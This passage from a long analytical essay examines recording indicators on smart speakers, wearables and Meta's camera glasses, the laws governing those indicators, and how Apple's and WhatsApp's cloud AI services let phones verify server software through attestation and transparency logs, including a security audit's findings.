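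*Hey Kimya, Is My Smart Speaker Spying on Me?* (De Vaere and Perrig, 2023) presents Kimya, a software framework that discards microphone data immediately unless the device generates a notification that the user can audit. Kimya needs no new hardware, and De Vaere and Perrig have applied it to a wake-word detector. However, the manufacturer has to install it, so an owner who distrusts the manufacturer needs some way to confirm that it is installed.

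### Microphones that people wear

A smart speaker stays in one room, but several companies now sell microphones that people wear. In 2025 Amazon bought Bee, a startup whose wristband listens to conversations and turns them into reminders and to-do lists (Fortune, 2025). *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) lists three other devices that listen continuously: Friend, Limitless and Omi.

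Bee has a mute button. According to AI Directory's summary of a TechCrunch test, a button starts and stops recording, and a green light flashes while the device records. For a bystander who notices the light and knows what it means, the flashing is evidence that Bee is recording. An unlit light is weaker evidence that it isn't, for the same reasons as on the Echo: nobody can see whether the button cuts the microphone's power or changes a setting, and Amazon owns the company that makes the light and provides the summaries. Friend's 2026 model has a speaker, according to Campbell (2026), in *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse*, so people nearby may notice the pendant when it talks, but the speaker doesn't alert them when it is silently listening.

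Bystanders' protection therefore depends largely on the wearer's manners. In an article carried by Egypt Independent, a reporter who tried Bee and Plaud's NotePin S, a recorder that clips to a shirt, describes often leaving them in a backpack or a drawer. The reporter felt odd asking friends for permission to record during a game night.

Apple has put far more engineering into the problem. In September 2026 it announced two listening features for its new watches, the Series 12 and Ultra 4, and released them to developers in a test version on November 3, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). Live Rewind shows the wearer a transcript of the last 15 seconds of speech. Siri Recap takes notes on conversations throughout the day and summarises them. Both are optional, and the wearer can limit Siri Recap to certain times and places.

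Apple says the watch makes no audio recordings, so nobody can demand one. The sound goes into a buffer inside an exclave, the kind of protected environment that reportedly runs the MacBook Neo's camera dot. New sound continuously replaces the old, according to a passage of Apple's privacy paper quoted by 9to5Mac. In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, Fortuna (2026), who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, admires the design and expects an examiner would find no stored audio, but regards a company's statement that it has no access as "a claim to verify, not a claim to believe". *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) objects that a transcript is itself a kind of recording, which seems right from the point of view of the person whose words are in it.

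When the wearer uses Live Rewind, the watch plays a chime, even in silent mode, and shows an animation to alert people nearby. The chime plays when the wearer retrieves speech from the buffer, after the microphone has picked it up, so a quiet watch is no evidence that the buffer is empty.

Apple describes no comparable signal to bystanders for Siri Recap. The watch notifies the wearer when a schedule starts or stops the feature, but as Fortuna points out, the person across the table has no way to know. Apple leaves out labels for who said what and asks wearers to consider the people around them.

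Apple also warns that the summaries may be incomplete or wrong. According to the version of the reporter's article on KION, Bee mistook a remark about moving house for a sign that the reporter was anxious. If a watch wearer relies on a mistaken summary in a dispute over what a colleague said, the colleague cannot ask for the audio, because Apple's design deletes it. The deletion protects the colleague's privacy but also removes the best evidence against the summary.

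## The recording light on camera glasses

Meta's camera glasses, sold under Ray-Ban, Oakley and other names, have a small white light on the front of the frame. The light faces whoever is in front of the camera and is meant for them rather than for the owner, unlike the lamp on a laptop. Meta (2026) says in an FAQ that the light blinks briefly for a photo, keeps blinking throughout a video, and has no off switch. It blinks when content is "being captured for your gallery", meaning the collection of photos and videos that the wearer can keep and share.

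A laptop user who sees the camera light come on can close the lid, but only the wearer of camera glasses can stop them recording. A bystander who sees the light can object, turn away or leave. An unlit light may not help the bystander much either. *SB 1130* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on wearable recorders, includes a letter from Consumer Reports about a woman who realised during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician assured her that they weren't recording, but she had no way to check.

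A laptop's indicator light has to withstand malicious software, and a shared power line is a good defence against that. On camera glasses, the person with the most reason to defeat the light is often the owner, who has physical access to it. A shared power line guarantees that current reaches the light, but not that anyone can see it. Meta therefore needed a way for the glasses to check that the light was still visible and to respond, even against the wearer's wishes, if it was not.

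### Guarding the light against the wearer

Meta's first camera glasses, released in 2021, had a recording light but did not check whether it was covered, and some wearers tampered with it. From the second generation on, the glasses disable the camera while they detect that something is blocking the light.

Some owners then had the light itself disabled. The check for a covered light relied on the light being intact, so on 7 July 2026 Meta announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect damage to the light. Quartz (2026) describes the update as mandatory and the loss of the camera as permanent. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) pointed out that Meta did not explain how the glasses detect damage or say how many tampering attempts it had found.

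The glasses still checked the light only when a recording began, on the assumption that a light visible then would stay visible. On 27 August Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables division, announced that the camera would now also stop if someone covered the light during a recording. Kuo (2026), in *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording*, describes the change as turning a precondition, which a program tests once before it starts, into an invariant, which has to hold the whole time. Testing uses battery power, so the glasses presumably test at intervals, and a wearer could still record with the light covered between tests. Meta has not published the interval or said whether all its models behave alike.

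All these checks depend on detecting, from inside the glasses, whether people outside can see the light, and this detection can fail. Hamburg's data protection authority took a pair apart and published a report on 10 September 2026. According to a summary by PPC Land (2026), its investigators found that the check missed some coverings. The pair they examined most closely was a 2023 model, and at least some of their tests took place before the summer's updates, so the finding doesn't show how well the newest software performs.

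Kuo argues that a check a device performs on itself is only as strong as its owner's reluctance to modify the device, and contrasts Meta's approach with a patent application by Apple, published in August. Apple describes playing a sound as the signal, producing it inside a protected processor, and using a separate microphone to confirm that it actually played. Kuo believes this would not depend on the wearer's good faith. That seems too generous. A protected processor keeps other software away from the signal, but the wearer would still have the speaker and the microphone in their hands. (It is also only a patent application, and Apple may never build it.)

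### Counting tampered glasses

In September 2026, Himel told the news site Semafor that, by Meta's estimate, owners had interfered with the light on less than 0.1% of all glasses sold. Capelouto (2026), in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*, reports that Meta had disabled the cameras on thousands of pairs, leaving their owners with what are in effect Bluetooth headphones.

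Meta gave no exact count, but its partner EssilorLuxottica reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025, and a tenth of a percent of 7 million is 7,000. The estimate also covers pairs sold in other years, and each further million would raise the ceiling by 1,000. Since Meta said "less than", the number could also be well below the ceiling. "Thousands" is consistent with these figures.

These are presumably the pairs that the glasses' own checks caught. The total number of tampered pairs is that count divided by the share that the checks catch. Suppose the checks caught 5,000 pairs (an invented number). If they catch nine tampered pairs in ten, the total is about 5,600, or 0.08% of 7 million. If they catch one in ten, the total is 50,000, or 0.7%, which is seven times Meta's ceiling. Meta can't easily find out which is closer, because a tampered pair that escapes the checks looks to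 Meta like an intact one.

The checks may miss some tampering. The 2021 glasses, which count among the glasses sold, have no check for a covered light, and Hamburg's investigators found coverings that the check on a later model did not detect. A light broken in a fall might also register as tampering.

Even an accurate percentage of pairs with altered lights would be a poor guide to how many people have been filmed with the light hidden. One person can film hundreds of strangers with a single pair, and people who want to film strangers unnoticed have the most reason to tamper. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) describes a University of Sydney study of more than 350 "pick-up artistry" videos, in which men approach women in public and film the encounter from their own point of view. The researchers classified the behaviour in 60% of the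 videos as potentially harassing, and found that the harassment tended to be more severe when the recording device seemed more covert. They studied covert filming in general rather than altered lights, but a hidden light makes such videos easier to shoot.

Himel argued in August that only "a tiny minority" try to get around the protections, and that the effort this takes shows that the protections work. The updates have probably made tampering harder. But Himel described the contest to Semafor as "a little bit of a cat and mouse game" and didn't expect it to end.

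### Whether bystanders notice it

If Meta's estimate is right, more than 99.9% of the glasses have a light that no one has tampered with. But a bystander still has to notice the light, and may not know it exists.

Wang and colleagues surveyed bystanders and current or potential wearers in China, and most people in both groups did not consider the recording light sufficient.

| Answer | Bystanders | Wearers |
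|---|---|---|
| The light is sufficient | 41.3% | 35.3% |
| *Why it falls short* | | |
| Too small, easily overlooked | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Means nothing to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| The wearer can block it on purpose | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| *What people would prefer to have as well* | | |
| A sound | 71.7% | 58.6% |
| A stronger visual signal | 60.8% | 47.4% |
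| A notice on nearby smartphones | 41.3% | 24.6% |
| The wearer saying so | 34.5% | 59.7% |
| Nothing, the light alone is enough | 6.1% | 18.5% |

The first and last rows come from different questions, so they need not conflict. Presumably many people who rated the light as adequate still wanted something in addition to it. Wearers were no more satisfied with the light than bystanders were, even though wearers would have to put up with any beeping.

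The survey may make the light seem more effective than it is, because the researchers showed participants photographs that marked its position and explained what it meant before they answered. People who encounter the glasses in public don't get that explanation. On the other hand, the researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists and the wearers through enthusiast groups and brand communities. More than 80% of participants had a degree, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever owned or used such glasses. The questions were about recording lights on camera glasses generally, not just Meta's.

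More importantly, the survey measured opinions. It found that 41.6% of bystanders consider the light easy to overlook, but the share who actually overlook it could be far higher or lower. In their laptop experiment, Portnoff and colleagues measured detection by turning on a camera light while people did other tasks and asking afterwards what they had noticed. A similar experiment for glasses would have people talk to a wearer while the glasses recorded them, at different distances and light levels.

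Hamburg's tests come closest to showing whether people notice the light, although they measured only whether it is visible. According to PPC Land, the investigators found the light essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. Indoors, only people who stood close and looked straight at the frame could see it. During video recording, the light on the newer Gen 2 model switches between off and bright, which the investigators thought somewhat easier to see than the 2023 model's switching between dim and bright. The investigators knew where to look and what to look for, so bystanders would probably do worse.

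Meta disagrees, saying it conducted "significant testing" to find a brightness visible even during the day, but it gives no distances, lighting conditions or detection rates. All Global News' *Facebook Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* reports that soon after the 2021 glasses went on sale, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the company's main privacy regulator in Europe, asked Facebook (as Meta was then called) for evidence that the light effectively informs bystanders. Until Meta publishes its results, Hamburg's account is the better evidence because it at least describes the conditions under which the light fails.

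Meta defends using only a light. The glasses make a shutter sound that the wearer can hear, but Meta says it is "simply not practical" to make that sound loud enough for others to hear. It also argues that people already know recording lights from laptops and old video cameras, and that phones and action cameras don't have such a light.

The comparison with phones is weak. Gene Kang, a lawyer whom Hong interviewed, points out that when someone holds up a phone to your face, you can already tell what they are doing. Camera glasses don't require that gesture, so the light has to alert you instead.

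The objection to sound is stronger, at least for long videos. Glasses that beep throughout a concert or a lecture would disturb the people nearby. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten pairs of people, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced user, and found that with every way of alerting bystanders, a signal that people notice also disrupts what they are doing. But a sound can be useful even if it doesn't carry across a street. The chime on Apple's watch only has to reach the person across the table, which is about how far away the woman in the café was sitting.

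In August, Meta began an advertising campaign to teach people what the light means. A billboard in Los Angeles says, "The light lets everyone around you know when you do." TNW's *Meta’s glasses now stop recording if you cover the LED* criticizes the campaign for asking bystanders to learn a signal, when European law puts the duty on the person recording. The campaign can't make the light brighter, but it could help with one of the problems in the survey, that the light means nothing to people who don't know about it.

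Some bystanders have stopped relying on the light. Yves Jeanrenaud, a professor, wrote a free phone app called Nearby Glasses that alerts its user when Meta glasses are nearby, and people have downloaded it more than 100,000 times. The app works even if the wearer has tampered with the light or the bystander isn't looking at the wearer's face. But it detects only the glasses, not whether they are recording, and Jeanrenaud calls it "an imperfect approach".

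### Pictures taken for the assistant

The man in the café may have been asking Meta AI, the built-in assistant, about something in front of him rather than taking a photo to keep. Meta says only that the light signals capture for the gallery. Hamburg's investigators found that on the Gen 2 glasses the light does not come on when the wearer talks to Meta AI about the surroundings. On the 2023 model it glows dimly.

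An assistant generally needs a picture of what the wearer is looking at to answer a question about it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example of this in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026): the provider analyses an image from the camera feed "in which other persons appear".

Meta says that gallery photos stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them to a phone, and that nobody else sees them unless the wearer shares them. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when the wearer shares a picture with Meta AI, contractors may sometimes review it to improve the product, after filtering to remove identifying information. A lawsuit alleges that reviewers in Kenya watched footage of people undressing and having sex. In Europe, Meta also uses wearers' interactions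 with the assistant to train its AI models unless the wearer opts out. If Hamburg's finding is right, the light on the Gen 2 glasses comes on for gallery photos, which stay with the wearer by default, but not for pictures that may go to Meta.

Meta says the light is there so that people know about a photo or video the wearer could "save to [their] gallery and share with others". If the light's job is to warn people about the wearer, a picture the wearer never gets to keep needs no warning. But a bystander may be just as worried about the company as about the wearer.

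The separation of interests that Do and colleagues describe, covered in the discussion of microphones, explains why Meta can be a good guardian in one case and a doubtful one in the other. When a wearer covers the light to film strangers, Meta gets bad publicity and perhaps new regulation, so it has good reason to side with the bystander. When a wearer asks the assistant a question, Meta receives the picture and also decides whether the light comes on.

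A future product could make this gap much wider. In July 2026, the same week Meta announced its damage check, the Financial Times reported that the company was testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, the glasses would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer could later ask the assistant about things they had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off while the glasses did this, though the plans could change. Meta would not store the raw photos and sound, and the wearer would not be able to access them.

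Glasses that took one photo every five seconds would take 720 an hour, and a light that blinked for each would blink all day. Bystanders would learn nothing from it about any particular moment, and they might come to ignore it even when the wearer was making an ordinary video. This is a good reason to use a different signal but not much of a reason to have none, because a bystander would still want to know that the person opposite was wearing glasses that take in everything. Deleting the raw material doesn't remove the need for a signal either. If the wearer can ask the next day what a colleague said, the glasses have kept something of the conversation, much as Apple's watch keeps a summary after it discards the sound.

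Mark McCreary, a lawyer Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, welcomed the check for damage but thought it conflicted with the reported prototype. He said a cynic might see the announcement as a distraction. Meta told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it does not comment on internal prototypes and pointed to its Aria research glasses, which it says can help people without capturing photos and videos the way traditional cameras do. Himel's August announcement kept to the narrower promise that the light should alert bystanders to photos and videos captured "for someone's gallery".

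Even if the light came on for every picture, it would not show bystanders what happened to the picture afterwards, and it would look the same whether or not facial recognition was running. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and *Wired* reported that the glasses' software contained facial recognition that someone could trigger manually to identify people the glasses had previously encountered. Meta changed the software later that month. Hamburg's investigators found empty database tables for grouping faces in the companion phone app, but could not confirm that the glasses were identifying anyone. Himel told Semafor that facial recognition is "not something we're looking to do right now".

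### Rules about recording lights

California came close to regulating the light this year. Senate Bill 1130, by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, began in February as a measure against secret recording in places of business and disabling indicator lights. It covered wearers and people who sell the means to tamper, but did not require manufacturers to fit a light. Reyes added that requirement at the request of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amended bill would have barred anyone from selling a wearable recorder in California unless it had a light, sound or other indicator "prominent enough that a reasonable person in the vicinity would be aware" of the recording.

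This sets a standard for what bystanders notice, and having a light is not enough to meet it. If Hamburg's findings are right, Meta's light might well fail the standard outdoors. A manufacturer would have had good reason to run the missing detection experiment, because a court could have asked for the results.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he accepted that invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but objected that the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices and that it duplicated existing privacy law. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, had also argued that existing law was enough.

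Newsom had a point about the scope. The July version defined a "wearable recording device" as anything worn on the body that can send the data it receives to another device. Read literally, that includes a fitness tracker, but Reyes could have fixed this drafting problem without giving up the standard. Newsom's claim of duplication is less convincing, because the laws he cited forbid certain recordings but don't help a person find out that someone is making one.

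It is unclear how the bill would have applied to sensing for AI. Its ban on using technology to disable an indicator applied only where the device "would otherwise indicate" that it was capturing sound or video, so it would not have applied where the manufacturer had chosen to leave the light off. The manufacturer's duty applied whenever the device was "recording", but Meta could have argued that glasses which discard the raw sound and pictures do not record.

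A Louisiana law enacted this year deals with part of that problem. With certain exceptions, it requires people who wear smart glasses to tell others in a direct conversation when they are recording or transcribing. Covering transcription matters because software can transcribe speech without keeping any sound. But the law relies on wearers to speak up, and it doesn't help people nearby who aren't in the conversation. In October, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require visible recording indicators and forbid devices from identifying non-users by their biometric data. In July, New York's courts barred glasses with cameras from their buildings, which number more than 1,240. Guards who can recognise the glasses can enforce that ban without knowing whether a recording light is on.

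In Europe, doubts about the light predate Meta's glasses. In 2019 the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, wrote that lights and sounds on smart glasses "are not efficient" at informing people in crowded public places. France's regulator, the CNIL, similarly said in June 2026 that such indicators have a limited range and "therefore appear insufficient". It also said that wearers should obtain consent where appropriate.

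A light is an especially poor way to obtain consent because it comes on when the capture happens. For a still photo on the 2023 model, it flashes for about a second, and the picture has already been taken by the time a bystander notices. Hamburg's authority concluded that the light does not meet the requirements for consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. People have to receive the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, and agree before the processing begins. The authority considers that a wearer who relies on consent must do more, such as announce the recording or wear a visible sign.

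The EDPB's October statement puts more of the burden on manufacturers. The GDPR exempts a person who uses the glasses for purely personal purposes, such as sending a photo to a relative, but not the companies that make the glasses or run the assistant. Where those companies decide why and how to process the data, the EDPB says, they "should not rely on the users' actions" to inform bystanders. This applies to pictures taken for the assistant as well as those saved to the gallery, so Meta could not answer a complaint that the light was off by saying that the wearer should have told bystanders. The chair of the EDPB, Anu Talus, suggested bright lights, sounds, smartphone notifications or distinctive designs, and said the warnings must be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date".

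German law could go further and keep the glasses off the market. It bans devices that are disguised as everyday objects and intended to film or listen to people unnoticed. Reuters' *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses* (2026) reports that in August the digital rights group HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta and retailers that sell the glasses. According to Notebookcheck, HateAid argues that one model is almost impossible to distinguish from the ordinary Ray-Ban sunglasses it is based on, and wants tamper-proof indicators that bystanders notice. If the case goes ahead, the light's visibility could matter a good deal, since Meta could cite a conspicuous light as proof that it did not intend the glasses to film people unnoticed.

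Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have since asked for a coordinated EU position on smart glasses. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that safeguards were necessary but said she was confident in the existing rules. Member states are also backing amendments to the GDPR that could make it easier for companies to train AI on what the glasses record. The amendments would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for such training and would remove the unconditional right to object. Bystanders already struggle to use that right because they first have to know that the glasses captured them.

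## Cloud AI services that prove which software they run

An indicator light can't show users what happens to a picture or message after it reaches a company's server. Users can't inspect the server, so they have to rely on what the company tells them. WhatsApp protects ordinary messages with end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in the chat can read them. But an AI model has to read a message to summarise it, and the largest models run on servers rather than phones.

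Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) explained why a company's promise about how it handles data is weak evidence. Outsiders generally can't verify a provider's claim that it doesn't log certain data, and a later version of the software might start logging that data by accident. Publishing the source code isn't enough, because a phone normally can't tell whether a server is running that code. In the service Apple introduced, also named Private Cloud Compute, the phone checks the server's software before sending anything. Meta has since built a similar service, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp.

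### How a phone checks a server

Private Processing runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), parts of a processor designed to keep their code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrator. On the AMD processors that Meta uses, each TEE holds a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server never receives.

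Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how a phone connects to such a machine. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first software to load, including the firmware and the kernel. This hash is the measurement. That software contains the expected hash of the next layer and checks it, so the measurement indirectly covers the next layer too.
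2. The phone sends the server a random number.
3. Software inside the virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement and a hash that covers both the new public key and the phone's random number. Each chip has its own signing key, which AMD certifies.
4. The phone checks the signature, using an AMD key built into the WhatsApp app, and looks for its own random number.
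5. The phone checks that the measurement is on a list of published software.
6. If every check succeeds, the phone sends the request over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Otherwise it closes the connection without sending any messages.

The random number shows that the processor made the report for this connection. The public key ties the report to the machine at the other end. Without the key, a dishonest operator could pass along a genuine report from a machine running the expected software and then read the messages on a different one.

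Suppose the published release has the measurement 91fe (invented and shortened, like the hashes in the café log), and an engineer at Meta adds a line of code that saves a copy of every message. The altered software has a different measurement, say 3b07. If the processor works as designed, the engineer can't make it sign 91fe while it runs the altered software, and the phone rejects 3b07 because it isn't on the list.

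The user still has to trust AMD, which designed the processor and guards the key behind its certificates, and Meta's app, which makes the comparison. The phone checks only the hash of the server's software, so the value of the check depends heavily on how a hash gets onto the list.

### Why the list has to be a public log

If Meta could send each phone its own list, it could add 3b07 to the list on one journalist's phone. That phone would find a match and send the messages, while everyone else, including any researcher who checked, saw the ordinary list.

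A transparency log prevents this. It is a public list that can only be added to, and everyone can check that they see the same entries. The phone accepts a measurement only with proof that the log contains it. The engineer can still get 3b07 accepted, but only by adding it to the log. Researchers can then ask Meta for the software behind the entry, and Meta can satisfy them only with software that has exactly that hash. The log doesn't stop a company from approving bad software, but it makes the approval hard to hide afterwards.

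Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. A bad release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple could not substitute a clean version when it published, because the hash wouldn't match the log entry, but the bad release would already have processed users' data.

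Whoever keeps the log must also show everyone the same version. Meta's log is kept by the internet company Cloudflare. Meta commissioned a review of its system from the security company Trail of Bits. In that review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found that no hash linked one entry of the log to the next. Cloudflare could have shown two researchers different versions of an old entry, and they would have had to compare every entry to notice. If Cloudflare and Meta colluded, they could rewrite the log's history.

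Meta answered that an attacker would need two separate companies to cooperate, and said that future versions would not require trust in any particular third party. Its October 2026 paper still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party". Involving two companies is better than relying on one, but Cloudflare works for Meta here. Linking the log entries with hashes would make the arrangement depend less on Cloudflare's honesty.

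### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple designed its service around five requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How Apple tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it | The server deletes the data after it answers, and every restart makes anything left on its disk unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy rests on technical limits, not on company policy | Machines that only route traffic have no keys to decrypt requests |
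| No privileged runtime access | Staff can't get around the protections, even during an outage | The servers have no remote login or debugging tools, and only pre-specified logs and metrics can leave them |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one chosen user without attacking the whole system | Another company's relay hides the user's network address, so the equipment that assigns servers doesn't know who is asking |
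| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check the other promises and confirm that they examined the software in use | Apple publishes the log and the software, and phones refuse unlisted releases |

Attestation directly supports only the last of these, but it makes the others checkable. If researchers search a published release for a remote login program and find none, attestation lets them extend that finding to every server that reports the same measurement.

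Statelessness limits the damage if the software has a flaw, because an intruder finds only the requests the server is handling at the time. Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, has given up some of that protection for convenience. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced persistent server-side memory that works across a user's devices. The service therefore has to protect stored data as well as new requests, and a flaw could expose much more.

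Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the tools the company gives researchers. Anyone with a Mac that has at least 16 gigabytes of memory can download a release, check the log's consistency, start the server software in a virtual machine and send requests to demonstration models. Apple also publishes the source code of some important parts, including the program on the phone that enforces the check and the filter that limits what a server can log. The company offers up to $1 million for an attack that lets an outsider run any code on the service with any permissions, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

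These tools are an improvement on a privacy policy. But when Apple uses its original servers, it makes the phone, the server's processor and the software, and it approves each release. Researchers can examine the software, but they have to trust Apple that its processors report measurements accurately. This arrangement mostly lacks the separation of interests that Do and colleagues recommend for indicators.

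### Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended the service beyond its own hardware and data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software, can now run in Google's data centres, on servers that combine Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says its five requirements have not changed and its devices will trust only software Apple has approved.

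One of two protections Apple has added for this hardware is an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service, intended to counter supply-chain attacks. If someone secretly adds an unlisted server to the data centre, it should be detectable even if it produces valid attestations.

The other applies to components that an attacker could use to extract user data. Apple requires their attestations to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a forger who obtained one vendor's signing key would still need to defeat the other's hardware. Companies other than Apple also now vouch for what the machines are running, which isn't true of Apple's own servers. The requirement doesn't help if the approved software is flawed, since both vendors' chips would correctly report that software.

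Google owns the building and makes one of the chips, so it matters that the proof also depends on another company's hardware. Apple doesn't say which vendors it pairs for which components. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Apple and Google also built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it. Cloud customers usually have to trust this software or rely on the processor to keep it out of their virtual machines.

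Apple said in June that the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them. Apple also promised to publish a revised security guide and details of a research programme later in the year.

### How WhatsApp's system differs

Private Processing handles requests such as summarising unread messages or suggesting how to word a reply. Its aims are close to Apple's, and Meta likewise announced that outside researchers would be able to verify whether the service meets them. But Meta uses hardware from AMD and NVIDIA rather than making its own processors, Cloudflare keeps the log, and Fastly runs the relay that hides the user's network address. For someone who distrusts Meta, this is a better starting point than a system in which one company does everything.

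Some WhatsApp features now use the relay only while the phone is choosing a server. Later traffic can go directly through Meta's network, which may reveal the user's IP address. Meta argues that this doesn't let it steer a particular person to a particular server, because the phone has already picked the server at random, with strict limits on retries.

Outsiders can see less of WhatsApp's system than of Apple's. Apple publishes every production release for anyone to inspect, while Meta offers its programs to "eligible researchers". Meta also keeps its models and system prompts (standing instructions for handling requests) private. The log contains hashes of both, so Meta can't change a prompt without a new entry, but researchers can't read the prompt itself.

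WhatsApp users can, however, switch on a report that saves details of their requests on the phone. It lists the data the phone sent, the answer, and the attestation of every TEE that handled the request. An expert could later compare those attestations with the log. The report is off by default, so most people probably won't have one when they need it.

### What the reviewers of WhatsApp's system found

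Six Trail of Bits consultants examined Private Processing in February 2025, before its launch, with full access to the source code. The final report by Hess and colleagues, dated August 2025, lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Trail of Bits discussed them publicly in April 2026 in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

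Each of the eight serious issues involved an assumption that the phone's check depended on.

| Assumption that failed | What the reviewers found | What Meta changed |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement covers everything that affects the software | The virtual machine loaded settings that the measurement did not cover | It now strictly limits what the settings can contain |
| The measurement covers everything that affects the software | It also loaded an unmeasured description of the server's hardware | Start-up software now checks the description against a hash inside the measurement |
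| The attestation is recent | An attacker could reuse an old one | Each attestation now includes the phone's random number |
| The processor's firmware is up to date | The phone relied on the version number that the firmware itself supplied | The phone now checks the number against AMD's certificate |
| Somebody watches the log | The phone accepted entries from unmonitored test logs | The phone now accepts only specified logs |
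| The graphics processor is genuine | The system did not verify NVIDIA's attestation | The virtual machine now verifies it before the service starts |
| The attested processor belongs to Meta | The phone did not distinguish Meta's processors from other AMD processors | Meta now logs the identities of its processors (partly resolved) |
| Reviewers can match the software to its source | Outsiders could not rebuild it | Meta automated its builds and used more open-source code (partly resolved) |

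Unmeasured inputs are a particular problem for attestation. An insider could have used the settings to make the approved software load malicious code. The processor would still have measured that software correctly and the phone would have found it in the log, so every check on the phone would have succeeded and the user would have had no sign of the attack.

An attacker who once extracted the keys of a genuine virtual machine could have kept presenting its stale attestation to phones from a fake server anywhere in the world. An insider would have had an easier route through the test logs. In the earlier example, the engineer could have entered 3b07 in a log that nobody read.

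Three of the medium-severity issues could have helped insiders identify or target particular users. In two of them, Meta could have given one person a distinctive encryption key and then recognised that person's requests. Phones now fetch these keys from Fastly instead. Like the remedy for the list of software, this is meant to prevent one user from receiving something different from everyone else.

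By August 2025 Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, giving reasons for those eight, none of which was rated above "low" severity. Trail of Bits wrote in April that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy model. This seems slightly generous, because the firm's report still lists two of the high-severity issues as only partly resolved.

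The consultants found these flaws before launch, and nothing in their review suggests that anyone exploited them. The 28 issues are not a complete count, because the consultants had limited time and did not test physical attacks or examine the systems of Cloudflare and Fastly. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) explains that a second company reviewed the message summarisation service for Meta. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 findings across the two reviews, though some may overlap.

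Trail of Bits concludes that these were implementation mistakes, not basic defects in TEEs, and that other companies are likely to repeat them. A user can't tell from the result of the phone's check whether a service was implemented carefully.

### Whether outsiders can rebuild the software

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which the computer runs. The attestation contains a hash of the binary. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same binary. Researchers could then read the source, compile it and compare the resulting binary's hash with the one in the log. Otherwise, they have to trust the company's claim that the binary came from that source, or examine the binary directly.

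Hess and colleagues rated WhatsApp's lack of reproducible builds a high-severity issue. They describe how a dishonest developer might slip a small change into a start-up component during a legitimate update. The measurement would change, but everyone would expect that from an update. Meta has since restricted which components its developers can include and keeps records of where they come from. These records help Meta control its own staff more than they help an outsider who distrusts Meta. Trail of Bits says that full reproducibility remains difficult.

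flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical response to the June extension, makes a similar complaint about Apple. Without a reproducible build, it argues, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source is what the servers run. Apple has emphasised binaries instead. It promises to publish every production binary but only some of the source, and researchers can match each binary to the log by its hash.

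The criticism is correct about the source code, but outsiders can still examine what Apple runs by inspecting the binary, which contains any change that the source would have concealed. This takes far more skill and time than reading source code, so fewer people will do it and they will miss more. Reproducible builds would make checking easier, which matters because the arrangement depends on volunteers and bounty hunters choosing to check.

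flyingpenguin also uses the WhatsApp review as evidence against Apple, and here it overreaches. It describes the two systems as the same stack, although WhatsApp's runs on AMD processors and Apple's extension on Intel's. It also says that all eight serious findings involved an incomplete measurement, when only two did.

### When the operator owns the building

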